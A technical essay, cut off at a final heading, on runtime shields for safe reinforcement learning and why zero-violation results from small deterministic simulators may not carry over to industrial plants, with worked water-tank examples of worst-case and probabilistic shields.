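# Why safety results for shielded reinforcement learning in small deterministic simulators may not hold in industry

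## What a shield is and what its guarantee depends on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high reward. Its applications include board games, driving, manufacturing and trading. In a physical system, training can cause harm because the agent tries actions whose consequences it has not yet seen. Nothing in the method rules out harmful actions after training either.

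A shield is a runtime component that blocks or replaces the agent's action when a model of the environment predicts that the action could lead to an unsafe state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, lists shielding beside two other ways of making reinforcement learning safer: penalties in the reward, and a second cost function that constrains the learning. Those two methods discourage unsafe actions, while a shield stops them and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

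The first applications of shielded learning were computer games, and work on robots and driving followed only recently, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Whether a good result from a simulator would hold in a factory or a waterworks depends on the assumptions behind the guarantee, which engineers make when they compute the shield.

### The agent, its environment and the plant

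The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action, and the reward function assigns a number to each transition. At each step, the agent observes the state, chooses an action, and receives the next state and a reward. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to learn from experience.

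An environment is stochastic if taking an action in a given state can lead to several next states, each with some probability. In a deterministic simulator, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. The dimension of a system is the number of variables needed to describe its state. A tank of water may need only one, the water level, while a distillation column needs many, including temperatures, pressures and flows.

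The plant is the real industrial system under control, including its sensors and its actuators (the valves, pumps and motors that carry out commands). The nearest standard term is *controlled system* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An agent in a plant receives sensor readings and sends commands to actuators. In a simulator, it usually has direct access to the state, and its actions take effect exactly as programmed.

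### Before or after the agent's choice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017 preprint, published at AAAI 2018) introduced shields to reinforcement learning. Computer scientists had already used shields to enforce safety rules on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to inputs. The paper describes two places to put the shield.

A preemptive shield removes the unsafe actions at each step before the agent chooses from the rest. A post-posed shield acts after the agent has chosen, and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. If the agent ranks its actions by preference, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A post-posed shield also works with an agent whose policy is fixed after training, and that agent needs no information about the shield.

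A shield can choose the substitute for an unsafe action in several ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey with experiments, distinguishes replacement from projection. In replacement, the shield draws a safe action at random or hands over to a failsafe controller. In projection, it takes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. A backup policy is a failsafe controller that is simple enough to analyse and can bring the system to safety or keep it there. Krasowski and colleagues regard a backup policy as the only feasible substitute when there is too little time to work out the whole set of safe actions.

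None of these arrangements makes the agent itself safe. If a post-posed shield replaces an action and the agent credits the resulting reward to its original proposal, unsafe proposals can remain part of the learned policy. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing those proposals instead, but note that the agent may still make them. The system's safety therefore depends on keeping the shield in place after training, for as long as the agent runs.

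### Computing the shield of a simple tank

In a simple example, an agent must keep the level of a tank between 0 and 100 litres by opening or closing the inflow valve at each step. An open valve adds 2 litres per step, a closed valve adds none, and demand always removes 1 litre, so the level rises or falls by 1 litre. The system is deterministic, and its state has one dimension, the level.

The computation starts from a specification, which divides states into permitted and forbidden. Entering a forbidden state is a violation. For the tank, the forbidden states are levels above 100 and below 0, where a level below 0 represents demand the tank cannot meet. The specification leaves out the agent's objective, such as keeping the energy bill low. It can include rules about time, such as requiring a valve to stay open for three seconds after it opens. Computer scientists write such rules in temporal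 logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually be true.

The shield model lists the states that can follow each action in each state. It can be much smaller than a full description of the environment because it needs only the features that are relevant to safety. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must not hit buildings, for which the model can omit the temperature and the drone's destination.

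Engineers use a worst-case model when they need an absolute guarantee. The model lists the possible next states without probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent that may pick any of them. Könighofer and colleagues call such a model "deterministic", but unlike in a deterministic simulator, an action in their model may have several possible outcomes. The alternative is a probabilistic shield, which allows an action if the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state stays below a threshold.

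With specification and model in hand, a program searches backwards from the forbidden states. Call the set of forbidden states D₀. In each pass the program looks for states in which every available action has at least one possible next state in the set collected so far:

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, some possible next state of s under a lies in Dₖ}

The environment can force a violation from such a state whatever the agent does, so the program adds the state to the set as dangerous. The search stops when a pass adds nothing, which means it has reached a fixed point. The states outside the final set form the winning region. From each of them, the agent can choose actions that avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does within the model. In the drone example, one permitted cell next to a building is dangerous because the only available moves are north and east, and the wind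 can turn either into a collision. The drone has not crashed in that cell, but the shield must keep it from going there. The search time is proportional to the size of the model, so it is modest for a grid but can be prohibitive for a system with many variables. In that case, some researchers instead train a neural network to judge safety. This is called a learned safety filter, and it usually comes without a proof.

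The last step yields the shield. In each state of the winning region, the shield allows exactly those actions whose possible next states all lie in that region.

For the tank, the search ends after the first pass, which adds no states. At 100 litres, opening leads to 101, but closing leads to 99, so the state is not dangerous. At 0 litres, closing leads to −1, but opening leads to 1, so that state is not dangerous either. The winning region is therefore every level from 0 to 100. The shield forbids opening at 100 and closing at 0, and the agent may take either action at every other level.

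A person could have written those two rules without any search, but the search becomes useful if the valve wears out when it switches too often and so must keep each new position for three steps. The model then needs to track the valve's position and the number of steps for which it must still hold that position, as well as the level, which gives 101 × 2 × 3 = 606 states instead of 101. The search marks as dangerous a tank at 100 litres whose valve must stay open for another step and, one pass later, a tank at 99 litres whose valve must stay open for another two. The shield therefore has to stop the agent from opening a closed valve at 98 litres, three steps before the tank would overflow. The highest level at which it can allow opening is 97 litres and, by the same reasoning, the lowest level at which it can allow closing is 3 litres.

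Alshiekh and colleagues used a tank close to this second one, but their model does not assume exact flows. It allows any inflow from 1 to 2 litres a second through the open valve, and any outflow from 0 to 1. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the level could rise by 6 litres during the three seconds of compulsory opening if 2 litres a second flowed in and nothing flowed out. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps a reserve of 4 litres. Most of the difference between 97 and 93 litres comes from allowing for flows that nobody can predict exactly. The difference is small here, and the shield works for every pattern of flow within those ranges. The program had to solve a game with 602 states, and it computed the shield in less than a second.

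### The condition in the guarantee

If the system starts in the winning region, the shield can allow at least one action. Every allowed action can lead only to states in the winning region, so the same is true at every later step. The winning region contains no forbidden states, so the system never enters one.

A shield guarantees that no violation occurs if its model covers everything the plant can do, it receives the true state, and operation begins inside the winning region. None of these conditions concerns the agent, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody can interpret, at any stage of its training. This independence is the method's main attraction, but it means that safety depends entirely on the model and the state information.

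Either of two small changes to the basic tank makes the conclusion false. Suppose the supply pressure rises, so an open valve lets in 3 litres per step instead of the 2 in the model. At 99 litres, the shield allows the valve to open because the model predicts a level of 100, but the level reaches 101. Or suppose the gauge shows 99 litres when the tank holds 100. The shield again allows the valve to open, and the level again reaches 101. In both cases, the computation was correct and the shield followed its rules.

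Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can violate the specification only after the environment has departed from the model. In their construction, such a departure sends the game to what they call a paradise state, from which the shield can no longer lose. This choice is reasonable, because a shield that had to cope with environments outside its model could hardly allow anything. As a result, the proof places no requirement on the shield's behaviour once the plant has done something the model excludes.

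Könighofer and colleagues list among their key insights that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model, and that a shield cannot prevent harm that arises from a safety-relevant aspect the model lacks. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) likewise describes shielded decisions as safe "within the assumed model". Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be conformant, which means that its possible outcomes must include every outcome of the real system, both those due to chance and those due to the modeller's ignorance. A conformant model may be crude and include many outcomes that never happen, but the shield will then forbid more than necessary. Where no conformant model exists, they consider provably safe methods inapplicable.

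An example from mining shows how an omission can look reasonable. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use a textbook controller for a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run when the water is high, and it must stay off when methane is present, because it could ignite the gas. These rules conflict if high water and methane occur together, and the model includes the simplifying assumption that they never do. If they do, the system has left the winning region and the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues add a monitor that detects the broken assumption and a program that repairs the specification and computes a new shield. If repairing the assumptions is not enough, the program weakens the safety requirements. A designer can also choose a fallback in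 advance, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives braking and landing as examples for the drone. The original model does not guarantee that a fallback is safe either, since that model has turned out to be wrong.

The condition is easier to meet when the model can be generated from the simulator itself. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated grid world with a single function call, so the model and the simulator agree by construction. For an industrial plant, engineers have to build the model from physics, drawings and measurements. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful abstraction of a physical environment is difficult to obtain in practice.

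### Nominal and functional safety

Even a perfect model would not prevent failures in the equipment that carries out the shield's commands. If the tank is at 100 litres and the valve sticks open when the shield commands it to close, the tank overflows even though the command was correct.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, distinguish between nominal and functional safety. Nominal safety concerns whether the system makes safe decisions, assuming its hardware and software work without error. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs that could lead to a hazard. Functional safety is necessary but not sufficient, because a car with flawless electronics can still crash after a bad driving decision. A shield's proof is about decisions, so it addresses nominal safety, which is not sufficient either. A designer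 can include some faults in the model, for example by giving a valve a small probability of sticking, but the proof then covers only the faults the designer thought of.

IEC (2022), an overview of the IEC 61508 standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Every safety function has two properties, functionality and safety integrity. Functionality is what the function must do, such as opening a certain valve within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Safety integrity is the probability that it will do so under the stated conditions over a stated period. The proof behind a shield concerns functionality and does not establish how often the gauge, the computer and the valve will carry out the rule "no opening at 100 litres" when it applies.

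IEC also counts an incorrect specification, or the omission of a necessary safety function, among the failures that the standard addresses, along with software errors, human error and faults from maintenance and modification. If an operator relied on a shield as a safety function under this standard, a shield model that left out a dangerous outcome would plausibly count as a failure of functional safety too. In the narrower usage of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, it would be a nominal failure. How often such failures happen matters more than what they are called. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports a 1995 analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, which IEC cites. The analysis traced 44 per cent of the incidents mainly to the specification, 20 per cent to changes after commissioning, 15 per cent to design and implementation, and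 15 per cent to operation and maintenance. The sample is small and long predates shielded learning agents, so the percentages do not transfer to shields. They do suggest that mistakes in specifying what a plant can do, and what must not happen in it, were already a common cause of failure in conventional controllers.

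## What a result without violations in a small simulator shows

Researchers have mostly tested shields in simulators whose rules they wrote themselves or took from a software library. The review *Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (Arana-Arexolaleiba, Odriozola Olalde and Zamalloa, 2023) cautions that reinforcement learning algorithms do well in simulation but are not yet guaranteed to do as well in physical applications, especially safety-critical ones.

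Suppose a paper reports that a shielded agent went through its whole training without a violation. A reader who concludes that the same method would keep a plant safe relies on four premises:

1. The shielded agent committed no violations in the simulator.
2. The simulator matches the plant in every respect that bears on safety.
3. Engineers can compute and run a shield for the plant as the researchers did for the simulator.
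4. The runs were numerous and varied enough to bound the violation rate, so that a shield with a higher rate would probably have produced at least one violation.

If all four assumptions hold, the runs without violations give an upper bound on the violation rate in the simulator, and that bound also applies to the plant because the simulator matches it. The conclusion does not follow if any of the assumptions is false.

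A simulator test can show directly that no violations occurred, because the program can check every state the agent passes through. Experimenters can also design the test to include many varied runs, but the upper limit these place on the violation rate applies only to the simulator. The test is evidence that engineers could compute a shield for the plant only if the plant's model is about the size of the one tested. It offers no evidence that the simulator matches the plant, because the runs contain observations only of the simulator.

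Matching the plant more closely also tends to make the computation harder. A model of the basic tank in which only the level varies has 101 states. Adding supply pressure, water temperature and valve wear, each with ten possible values, raises this to 101,000. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists every state individually, which its developers say restricts it to small state spaces. Krasowski and colleagues, who work with continuous variables, report that one step of their method requires too much computation for higher-dimensional systems. A simulator small enough to make the computation easy therefore usually omits much of the plant.

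### When the shield model comes from the simulator

For a state s and an action a, let Sim(s, a) be the set of next states that the simulator can produce, Model(s, a) the set that the shield model lists, and Plant(s, a) the set that the plant can produce. Assume that the shield uses a worst-case model, receives the true state and starts in the winning region. It then prevents every violation in the simulator if, for all s and a,

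Sim(s, a) ⊆ Model(s, a),

and it prevents every violation in the plant if

Plant(s, a) ⊆ Model(s, a).

When a program derives the shield model from the simulator, the first condition holds before anyone runs a test. The proof already implies zero violations in the simulator, and the test would give the same result however the real plant behaved. If the real valve lets in 3 litres per step but the simulator and the shield model both assume 2, a million simulated steps will still pass without an overflow.

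Such a test can still fail. A violation would point to a bug in the search for dangerous states, in the conversion between file formats or in the code that applies the shield. Zero violations are therefore evidence that the implementation is correct. Treating them as evidence that the model is correct would be circular, because the model came from the same simulator.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduced MiniGridSafe in 2026, a toolkit that makes the shield model in this way. It extends MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds, with slippery tiles that can push the agent off course, "sticky" actions that may repeat without the agent choosing them again, and other moving characters. The toolkit then translates the finished grid into the input language of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, so the user does not have to write or read the PRISM code.

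A shield normally depends on a translation function, code that turns each observation into a state of the shield model. MiniGridSafe doesn't need one because the grid and the model use the same states. In a plant, engineers would have to write this function, and it would have to match imperfect sensor readings to the right state. A run without violations in MiniGridSafe doesn't test that code.

The toolkit's developers ran two demonstrations and averaged each over five training runs. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slips north or south with a probability of 0.1. Shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept violations low but not at zero, as expected of probabilistic shields. The unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training, even after it had learned to earn a reasonable reward. In the second, an adversary patrols a fixed route, but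 the shield model treats it as an opponent that tries to catch the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent learned to avoid the adversary persistently. This model is more pessimistic than the simulator, but the experimenters chose both. The paper presents these grids as playgrounds for learning the technique and calls building faithful models a "formidable challenge", so it makes no claim about industrial plants.

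The circularity is less obvious when researchers write the simulator and the shield model separately but from the same equations. One of the two benchmarks used by Krasowski and colleagues is a four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables: two for position, two for velocity, the tilt angle and its rate of change. At each step the simulator draws a random disturbance from a bounded set W and adds it to the drone's two accelerations.

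To build the shield, Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of safe states, the winning region, that allows for every disturbance in W. Since the simulator draws its disturbances from the same W, no draw can push the drone out of that set. They tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and the shielded agents committed no violations, "as expected". The simulator cannot produce gusts outside W, which would have tested the model.

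A test reveals more when the hazard and the shield's model come from different sources. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff simulated a six-joint robot arm that shares a worktable with a person. They base the shield's model of the person on an international standard for machine safety, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second. The shield uses the person's current position to calculate all the space they could occupy before the robot can stop. The robot continues only if its path stays clear of that space; otherwise it brakes.

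The simulated person replays a recording of real human movement. An arm in the recording could have moved faster than the standard assumes, and the test might then have exposed the error. An agent without a shield caused a safety-critical collision in about 20 per cent of episodes (attempts at the task) in the experiment with random goals. The shielded agent caused none. About 10 per cent of its episodes ended with the person walking into the robot after it had stopped, but the specification counts such contact as safe. The result is evidence about the part of the model that describes human movement, but only for the movements in the recording.

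### The environments in published tests

Thumm and Althoff overgeneralized when they wrote that earlier provably safe methods for Atari games, grid worlds and board games depend on a deterministic environment. A survey they co-authored with Krasowski and others compares 20 earlier methods that are not tied to one application. It labels the test environments of 12 as stochastic and those of 7 as deterministic, and leaves one unlabeled. One of the deterministic environments is a two-dimensional linear system on which Marvi and Kiumarsi (2022) tested a method that learns the system's dynamics as it runs. The table lists this system alongside environments from five other papers.

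| Work | Environment | Size | Randomness | Source of the shield model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Hot-water tank | Level, valve position and hold time; 602 game states | Flows vary within fixed ranges | Written by hand from the flow ranges |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 variables | None | The simulator's equations |
| Krasowski and colleagues | Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 variables | Bounded random disturbance | The simulator's equations and its disturbance set |
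| Marvi and Kiumarsi | Linear system | 2 variables | None | Learned from the system's behaviour |
| *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* | Slippery corridor, power management, two drone deliveries | 15, 797, 1,859 and about 87,000 states | Known transition probabilities | The complete model of the environment |
| *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | Slippery grid beside lava | Position on a small grid | Slips with probability 0.1 | Generated from the environment |
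| *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* | Grid with an adversary | Positions of agent and adversary on a small grid | None in the patrol route; the model assumes the worst case | Generated from the environment |
| Thumm and Althoff | Robot arm beside a person | 6 joints, plus the person's position | Random goals; one recording, randomly shifted | Speed limit from a safety standard; the robot's planned path |

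The stochastic environments in the table are mostly as small as the deterministic ones. The corridor, for example, measures five cells by three. The randomness in these environments also differs from that of a plant, because the experimenters chose the probabilities and gave them to the shield. A test with a slip probability of 0.1 shows whether the shield handles a known risk correctly, but not what happens when the tiles are more slippery than the model assumes. In a plant, nobody can look up the true probability.

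These tests differ more sharply in where the shield model comes from than in how random they are. The robot arm test is the only one in which the hazard and the shield model clearly come from different sources. In most of the others, the researchers knew the environment's rules completely and computed the shield from them.

### Repeated runs in a deterministic simulator

A long record without violations can rest on very little evidence. In a deterministic simulator, the next state is a function f of the current state and the action. If the agent has finished learning and follows a fixed policy π that assigns one action to each state, then

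sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

The starting state s₀ determines everything that follows. A thousand runs from s₀ therefore produce the same sequence of states and provide no more evidence than a single run.

Longer runs do not help much either. With N states, the sequence must return to an earlier state within N steps, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. For example, a policy for the basic tank might open the valve below 50 litres and close it otherwise. Starting at 50 litres, the level then alternates between 50 and 49, so a run of a million steps covers only two of the 101 levels. The shield acts only at 0 and 100 litres, so it never intervenes, and the record would be the same without it.

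A report of zero violations should therefore include the intervention rate, which is the share of steps at which the shield changes the agent's action. It should also include the number of violations that an unshielded agent commits in the same environment, which shows whether there was any danger to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues report both for the quadrotor, where the unshielded agents kept committing violations even after their learning had levelled off.

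Random starting states add some of the variety that a deterministic simulator lacks. If a share p of the possible starts leads to a violation, and the experimenters draw n starts independently, the probability that no run has a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. If they draw one start and repeat it n times, the probability stays at 1 − p. Independent draws therefore give a bound on p, but only for that policy, that simulator and that way of drawing starts. The basic tank has only 101 levels, so the experimenters could try them all.

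Exploration adds another kind of variety, because during training the agent tries random actions and keeps changing its policy, so the shield has to check many actions that a finished policy would avoid. Thumm and Althoff's agent acted entirely at random for its first 5,000 steps. However, successive episodes of one training run are not independent, because each policy develops from earlier experience. The ten independent runs per algorithm in the quadrotor benchmark, each with a different seed, are therefore stronger evidence than a single run ten times as long would be.

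Neither random starts nor exploration changes the rules of the simulator. In the basic tank, 101 levels and two actions make 202 combinations, each with a single outcome. Once the agent has tried them all, further runs cannot reveal anything new. In a plant, opening the valve at 99 litres may have different results on different days, because the pressure, the demand or the condition of the valve has changed.

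The robot arm experiment shows that many episodes can still contain little variety where it matters. Training consisted of 6,000 episodes, in 200 rounds of 30. The robot always started in the same position, but Thumm and Althoff drew its goal at random. They also shifted the recording of a person by up to 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction and delayed its start by up to a second. Every episode used the same recording, in which someone walks up to a table and turns a wrench, so the training covered many goals and timings but only one example of human behaviour. Thumm and Althoff planned to use more complex movements and then real robots.

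### The case for small simulators

Researchers still have good reasons to use small simulators. In a small model with known probabilities, a program can calculate the exact probability that a shielded agent will ever reach a forbidden state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* did this for most of the shields it compared. One was a variant of a common probabilistic shield that allows or blocks each action based on how much it adds to the lowest attainable risk. In the power management model, this shield allowed every action, so the violation probability was 0.479, the same as for an agent that ignored safety, although the permitted value was 0.01.

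In a plant, nobody could establish so precisely that a shield misses its safety threshold, because the true probability of an accident is unknown and operators cannot wait for enough accidents to estimate it. Even in the simulator, the researchers had to estimate the values from simulated runs for one shield that changes while it operates, and they warn of statistical imprecision. If a shield misses its threshold in a model with 797 states and fully known rules, that result gives no reason to trust it in a plant. A negative result in a small simulator can therefore be more conclusive than a positive one.

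Small simulators also make comparisons fast and easy to repeat. The same study tested four models with three agents and three risk thresholds, 36 combinations in all, and ran each on a single processor core. Its code and data are public, as are those of Krasowski and colleagues, who used their benchmarks mainly to find out which way of correcting unsafe actions interferes least with learning. Replacing an unsafe action worked better on average than projecting it onto the nearest safe one, and a penalty for triggering the shield improved learning further. With real equipment, a comparison over five algorithms and ten seeds would take far longer and would expose the equipment to the unshielded agents.

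The strongest argument in defense of the simulator tests is that they check the software, while the shield's safety rests on a proof. The proof covers every state and every permitted disturbance, including combinations that no test would reach. On this view, it is a mistake to complain that the runs are too few or too uniform to bound a violation rate.

Krasowski and colleagues consider their results "likely transferable" to real systems despite the low dimension of the benchmarks, because engineers often describe a complicated system by a simpler model with an added disturbance term for everything the model leaves out. Conformance checking, a family of methods for comparing a model with measurements, can then ensure that the model includes the behaviour recorded on the real system.

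This defence is sound, but the proof depends on assumptions that must be shown to hold in the plant, and a simulator result without violations does not show that. Conformance checking is the right kind of evidence for the assumption about the shield model because it uses data from the plant. However, it covers only the behaviour that the engineers recorded, and a recording from a quiet month may not include a dangerous pressure surge. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on more complex benchmarks before anyone draws firmer conclusions from their comparison about which method is best.

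Engineers have to measure the flow in the plant to find a disturbance bound that is wide enough to be true but narrow enough to leave the agent something to do. They cannot avoid this by choosing a very large bound. The limit of 93 litres in the tank of Alshiekh and colleagues assumes an inflow of at most 2 litres a second. If the engineers allowed for 10 litres a second, the level could rise by 30 litres during the three seconds the valve must stay open, and the shield would have to forbid opening it above about 70 litres. At 34 litres a second, even an empty tank could overflow before the valve may close again, so the shield could never allow the valve to open. Demand may go on draining the tank, so the winning region would be empty.

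## Why randomness changes the guarantee

The tank in the earlier examples loses exactly 1 litre at every step. In a real waterworks, demand varies, partly at random. Worst-case and probabilistic shields handle this randomness differently and provide different guarantees. The literature tends to obscure this difference by using "deterministic" to describe simulators, models and guarantees.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

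In a deterministic simulator, the word describes the test environment, which has only one next state for each state and action.

Könighofer and colleagues use "deterministic" for worst-case models in which the environment is a second player. In their drone example, the agent chooses to fly north, and the environment then chooses whether the drone goes north or the wind carries it north-east. They call the model deterministic because only one next state is possible once both have chosen. To build such a model from a Markov decision process, they delete the probabilities and let the environment pick among the outcomes. One reason to do so is a lack of data for estimating the probabilities.

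*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, contrasts deterministic with probabilistic shielding. In the thesis, "deterministic" describes the absolute guarantee.

None of these properties implies another. The quadrotor simulator of Krasowski and colleagues is not deterministic, because it draws random disturbances, but their worst-case model still gives an absolute guarantee there. A shield whose model lists a single outcome for each action can be perfectly safe in a deterministic simulator and unsafe in a plant where outcomes vary.

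### A tank with irregular demand

Suppose that demand in the basic tank is 0 instead of 1 litre with a probability of 0.05, independently at each step. An open valve then usually raises the level by 1 litre, but one time in twenty it raises it by 2. The old shield still allows the valve to open at 99 litres because its model predicts a level of 100. One time in twenty, the level reaches 101 and the tank overflows. If the agent opens the valve at 99 litres fifty times, the probability of at least one overflow is

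1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

An agent that earns a reward for keeping the tank full would soon reach fifty.

To repair the shield, the engineer lists both outcomes in a worst-case model. From a level of x litres, opening the valve leads to x + 1 or x + 2, and closing it leads to x − 1 or x. The search again finds no more dangerous states, because at 100 litres the agent can close the valve and end at 99 or 100, and at 0 litres it can open the valve and end at 1 or 2. The winning region is still every level from 0 to 100. The shield may allow opening only if both outcomes lie in that region, which requires x + 2 ≤ 100, so it forbids opening at 99 litres as well as at 100.

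The absolute guarantee holds again, but usable capacity is 1 litre smaller. The calculation does not use the probability of 0.05, so the engineer would get the same shield if demand failed in half of all steps or in one step in a million.

A worst-case shield ignores how likely each outcome is, which restricts the controller more with the worn valve, because that valve must keep each new position for three steps. When demand is irregular, the level can rise by 6 litres in that time, so the shield allows the valve to open only at levels up to 94 litres, compared with 97 when demand is constant.

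| Level at which the valve opens | Steps without demand that cause an overflow | Probability of overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 97 litres | At least one of three | 14.3% |
| 96 litres | At least two of three | 0.73% |
| 95 litres | All three | 0.0125% |
| 94 litres | Overflow impossible | 0 |

A worst-case shield forbids opening at both 95 and 97 litres, although the risk at 97 is more than a thousand times the risk at 95.

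### Disturbances without a limit

The repair works because demand has only two possible values. Suppose instead that the flow includes a random error w with a normal distribution (a bell curve). Large errors are rare, but their size has no limit. With the valve closed, the next level is x − 1 + w, and the tank overflows if w exceeds 101 − x. This can happen at any level, even when the tank is nearly empty, so every action in every state can lead to a forbidden state. The program therefore marks every level as dangerous in the first pass of the search, and the winning region is empty.

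If each step carries a violation risk of at least p whatever the agent does, no algorithm can raise the probability of n steps without a violation above (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. For a controller that acts once a second with a risk of exactly one in a million at each step, the probability of at least one violation is 0.36 per cent after an hour, 8.3 per cent after a day and 92.5 per cent after thirty days.

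Könighofer and colleagues usually state the risk over a finite number of steps, called the horizon, because even very rare events happen eventually. Without a horizon, a limit on risk would be almost as strict as a demand for no risk at all. They suggest setting the horizon to the length of a mission, the expected life of a battery or the time that a safety procedure takes. A drone's flight ends within the hour, but a waterworks runs for years and has no natural horizon. The length chosen matters because a 1 per cent risk could be excellent over ten years but unacceptable over an hour.

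Engineers can also cut off the error distribution at, say, four standard deviations. A worst-case model with that bound again gives an absolute guarantee, as long as no error exceeds it. If the controller acts once a second, a normally distributed error exceeds four standard deviations on the high side about 2.7 times a day, and six about once in 32 years. Most of these errors would do no harm, because the tank is seldom close to overflowing. Still, whoever chooses the bound is deciding how much risk to accept, and the proof does not justify that choice. The figures also assume that extreme errors follow the normal distribution, which takes a great deal of data to confirm.

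### Limiting the risk of each action

A probabilistic shield uses the probabilities that a worst-case model leaves out. Könighofer and colleagues cite faulty sensors and actuators as a reason to use one. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

The basic tank with constant demand shows the problem. Suppose the valve sometimes stays open when the shield commands it to close. In a worst-case model, the level may then rise whatever the agent does. The search marks 100 litres as dangerous in its first pass, 99 in its second and so on, until no safe level remains. If the probability of failure is one in a thousand per command, however, an overflow from 99 litres takes at least two failures, which has a probability of about one in a million. (This assumes that failures are independent. A valve that has stuck once may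 well stay stuck, and then a lower level gains only time.)

To compute a probabilistic shield, a program first works out the lowest risk that any choice of actions can achieve. Let Rₕ(s) be the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. For an unsafe state, Rₕ(s) = 1. For every other state, R₀(s) = 0 and

Rₕ(s) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Rₕ₋₁(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the risk of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards, and the minimum picks the safest action. The program starts at h = 0 and works upwards, in a time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The shield then allows an action if its sum is no larger than a threshold ε.

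In the tank with irregular demand, opening the valve at 99 litres brings the level to 100 with probability 0.95 and causes an overflow with probability 0.05. From 100 litres the agent can close the valve without risk, so the sum is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 allows the action, and one with a threshold of 0.01 blocks it. For the worn valve, a threshold of 0.01 lets the agent open it at up to 96 litres, which recovers 2 of the 3 litres lost under the worst-case shield.

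Some shields use a relative threshold instead. Cano Córdoba defines one that allows an action if its chance of avoiding harm is at least λ times the best chance available in that state. If λ is 0.6 and the best action avoids harm with probability 0.75, the relative rule accepts any action with a probability of at least 0.45, whereas an absolute threshold of 0.6 would reject those below 0.6. The relative rule always allows at least one action, but it becomes more lenient as the best available chance of avoiding harm falls. Under the absolute rule, a state may have no acceptable action, and the shield must then fall back on the safest one.

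### How permitted risks add up

The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but nothing forces the agent to do so. The shield applies the same assumption at the next step and grants the same allowance again.

Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states that the agent passes through in four steps. At each step, action A is harmless, while action B leads to a bad state with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise moves the agent on. The specification permits a total risk of at most 0.1 over the four steps, so a policy that takes B once is acceptable. At every step, B passes the shield's check, because the agent could take A from then on and the remaining risk would be exactly 0.1. An agent that takes B all four times therefore never triggers the shield, and its risk of reaching a bad state is

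1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

more than three times the permitted value.

The article discusses two stricter rules. The first allows B only if the agent has not taken it before. Könighofer and colleagues object that rules of this kind are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they restrict the agent because of past risks that it survived. The second forbids B altogether, which works in the chain but in other environments often leaves no permitted action even though safe policies exist. Könighofer and colleagues choose the rule that permits B every time, and they acknowledge that it can fail to meet the specification.

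The objection to counting past risks is partly right. Once the agent has survived the first B, the risk from that point on is again only 0.1. But a plant owner or regulator has to judge the system before it starts, when all four risks lie ahead, so the relevant figure for them is 0.34.

A long enough horizon can make the gap arbitrarily wide. In an example from Cano Córdoba, an action either causes harm or returns the agent to its previous state. If the action causes harm 1 per cent of the time, a shield that requires 99 per cent of the best available safety allows it, but an agent that keeps repeating it is certain to come to harm eventually. Similarly, each opening of the worn valve at 96 litres has a 0.73 per cent risk of overflow, which is below a threshold of 1 per cent, but the probability of at least one overflow in a hundred openings is about 52 per cent.

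Lowering the threshold is a crude remedy. If the agent may take a risk at all four steps, keeping the total risk in the chain at 0.1 requires a threshold of about 0.026 for each step. The shield would then block B every time, including the one use that the specification permits.

### Guaranteeing the total risk

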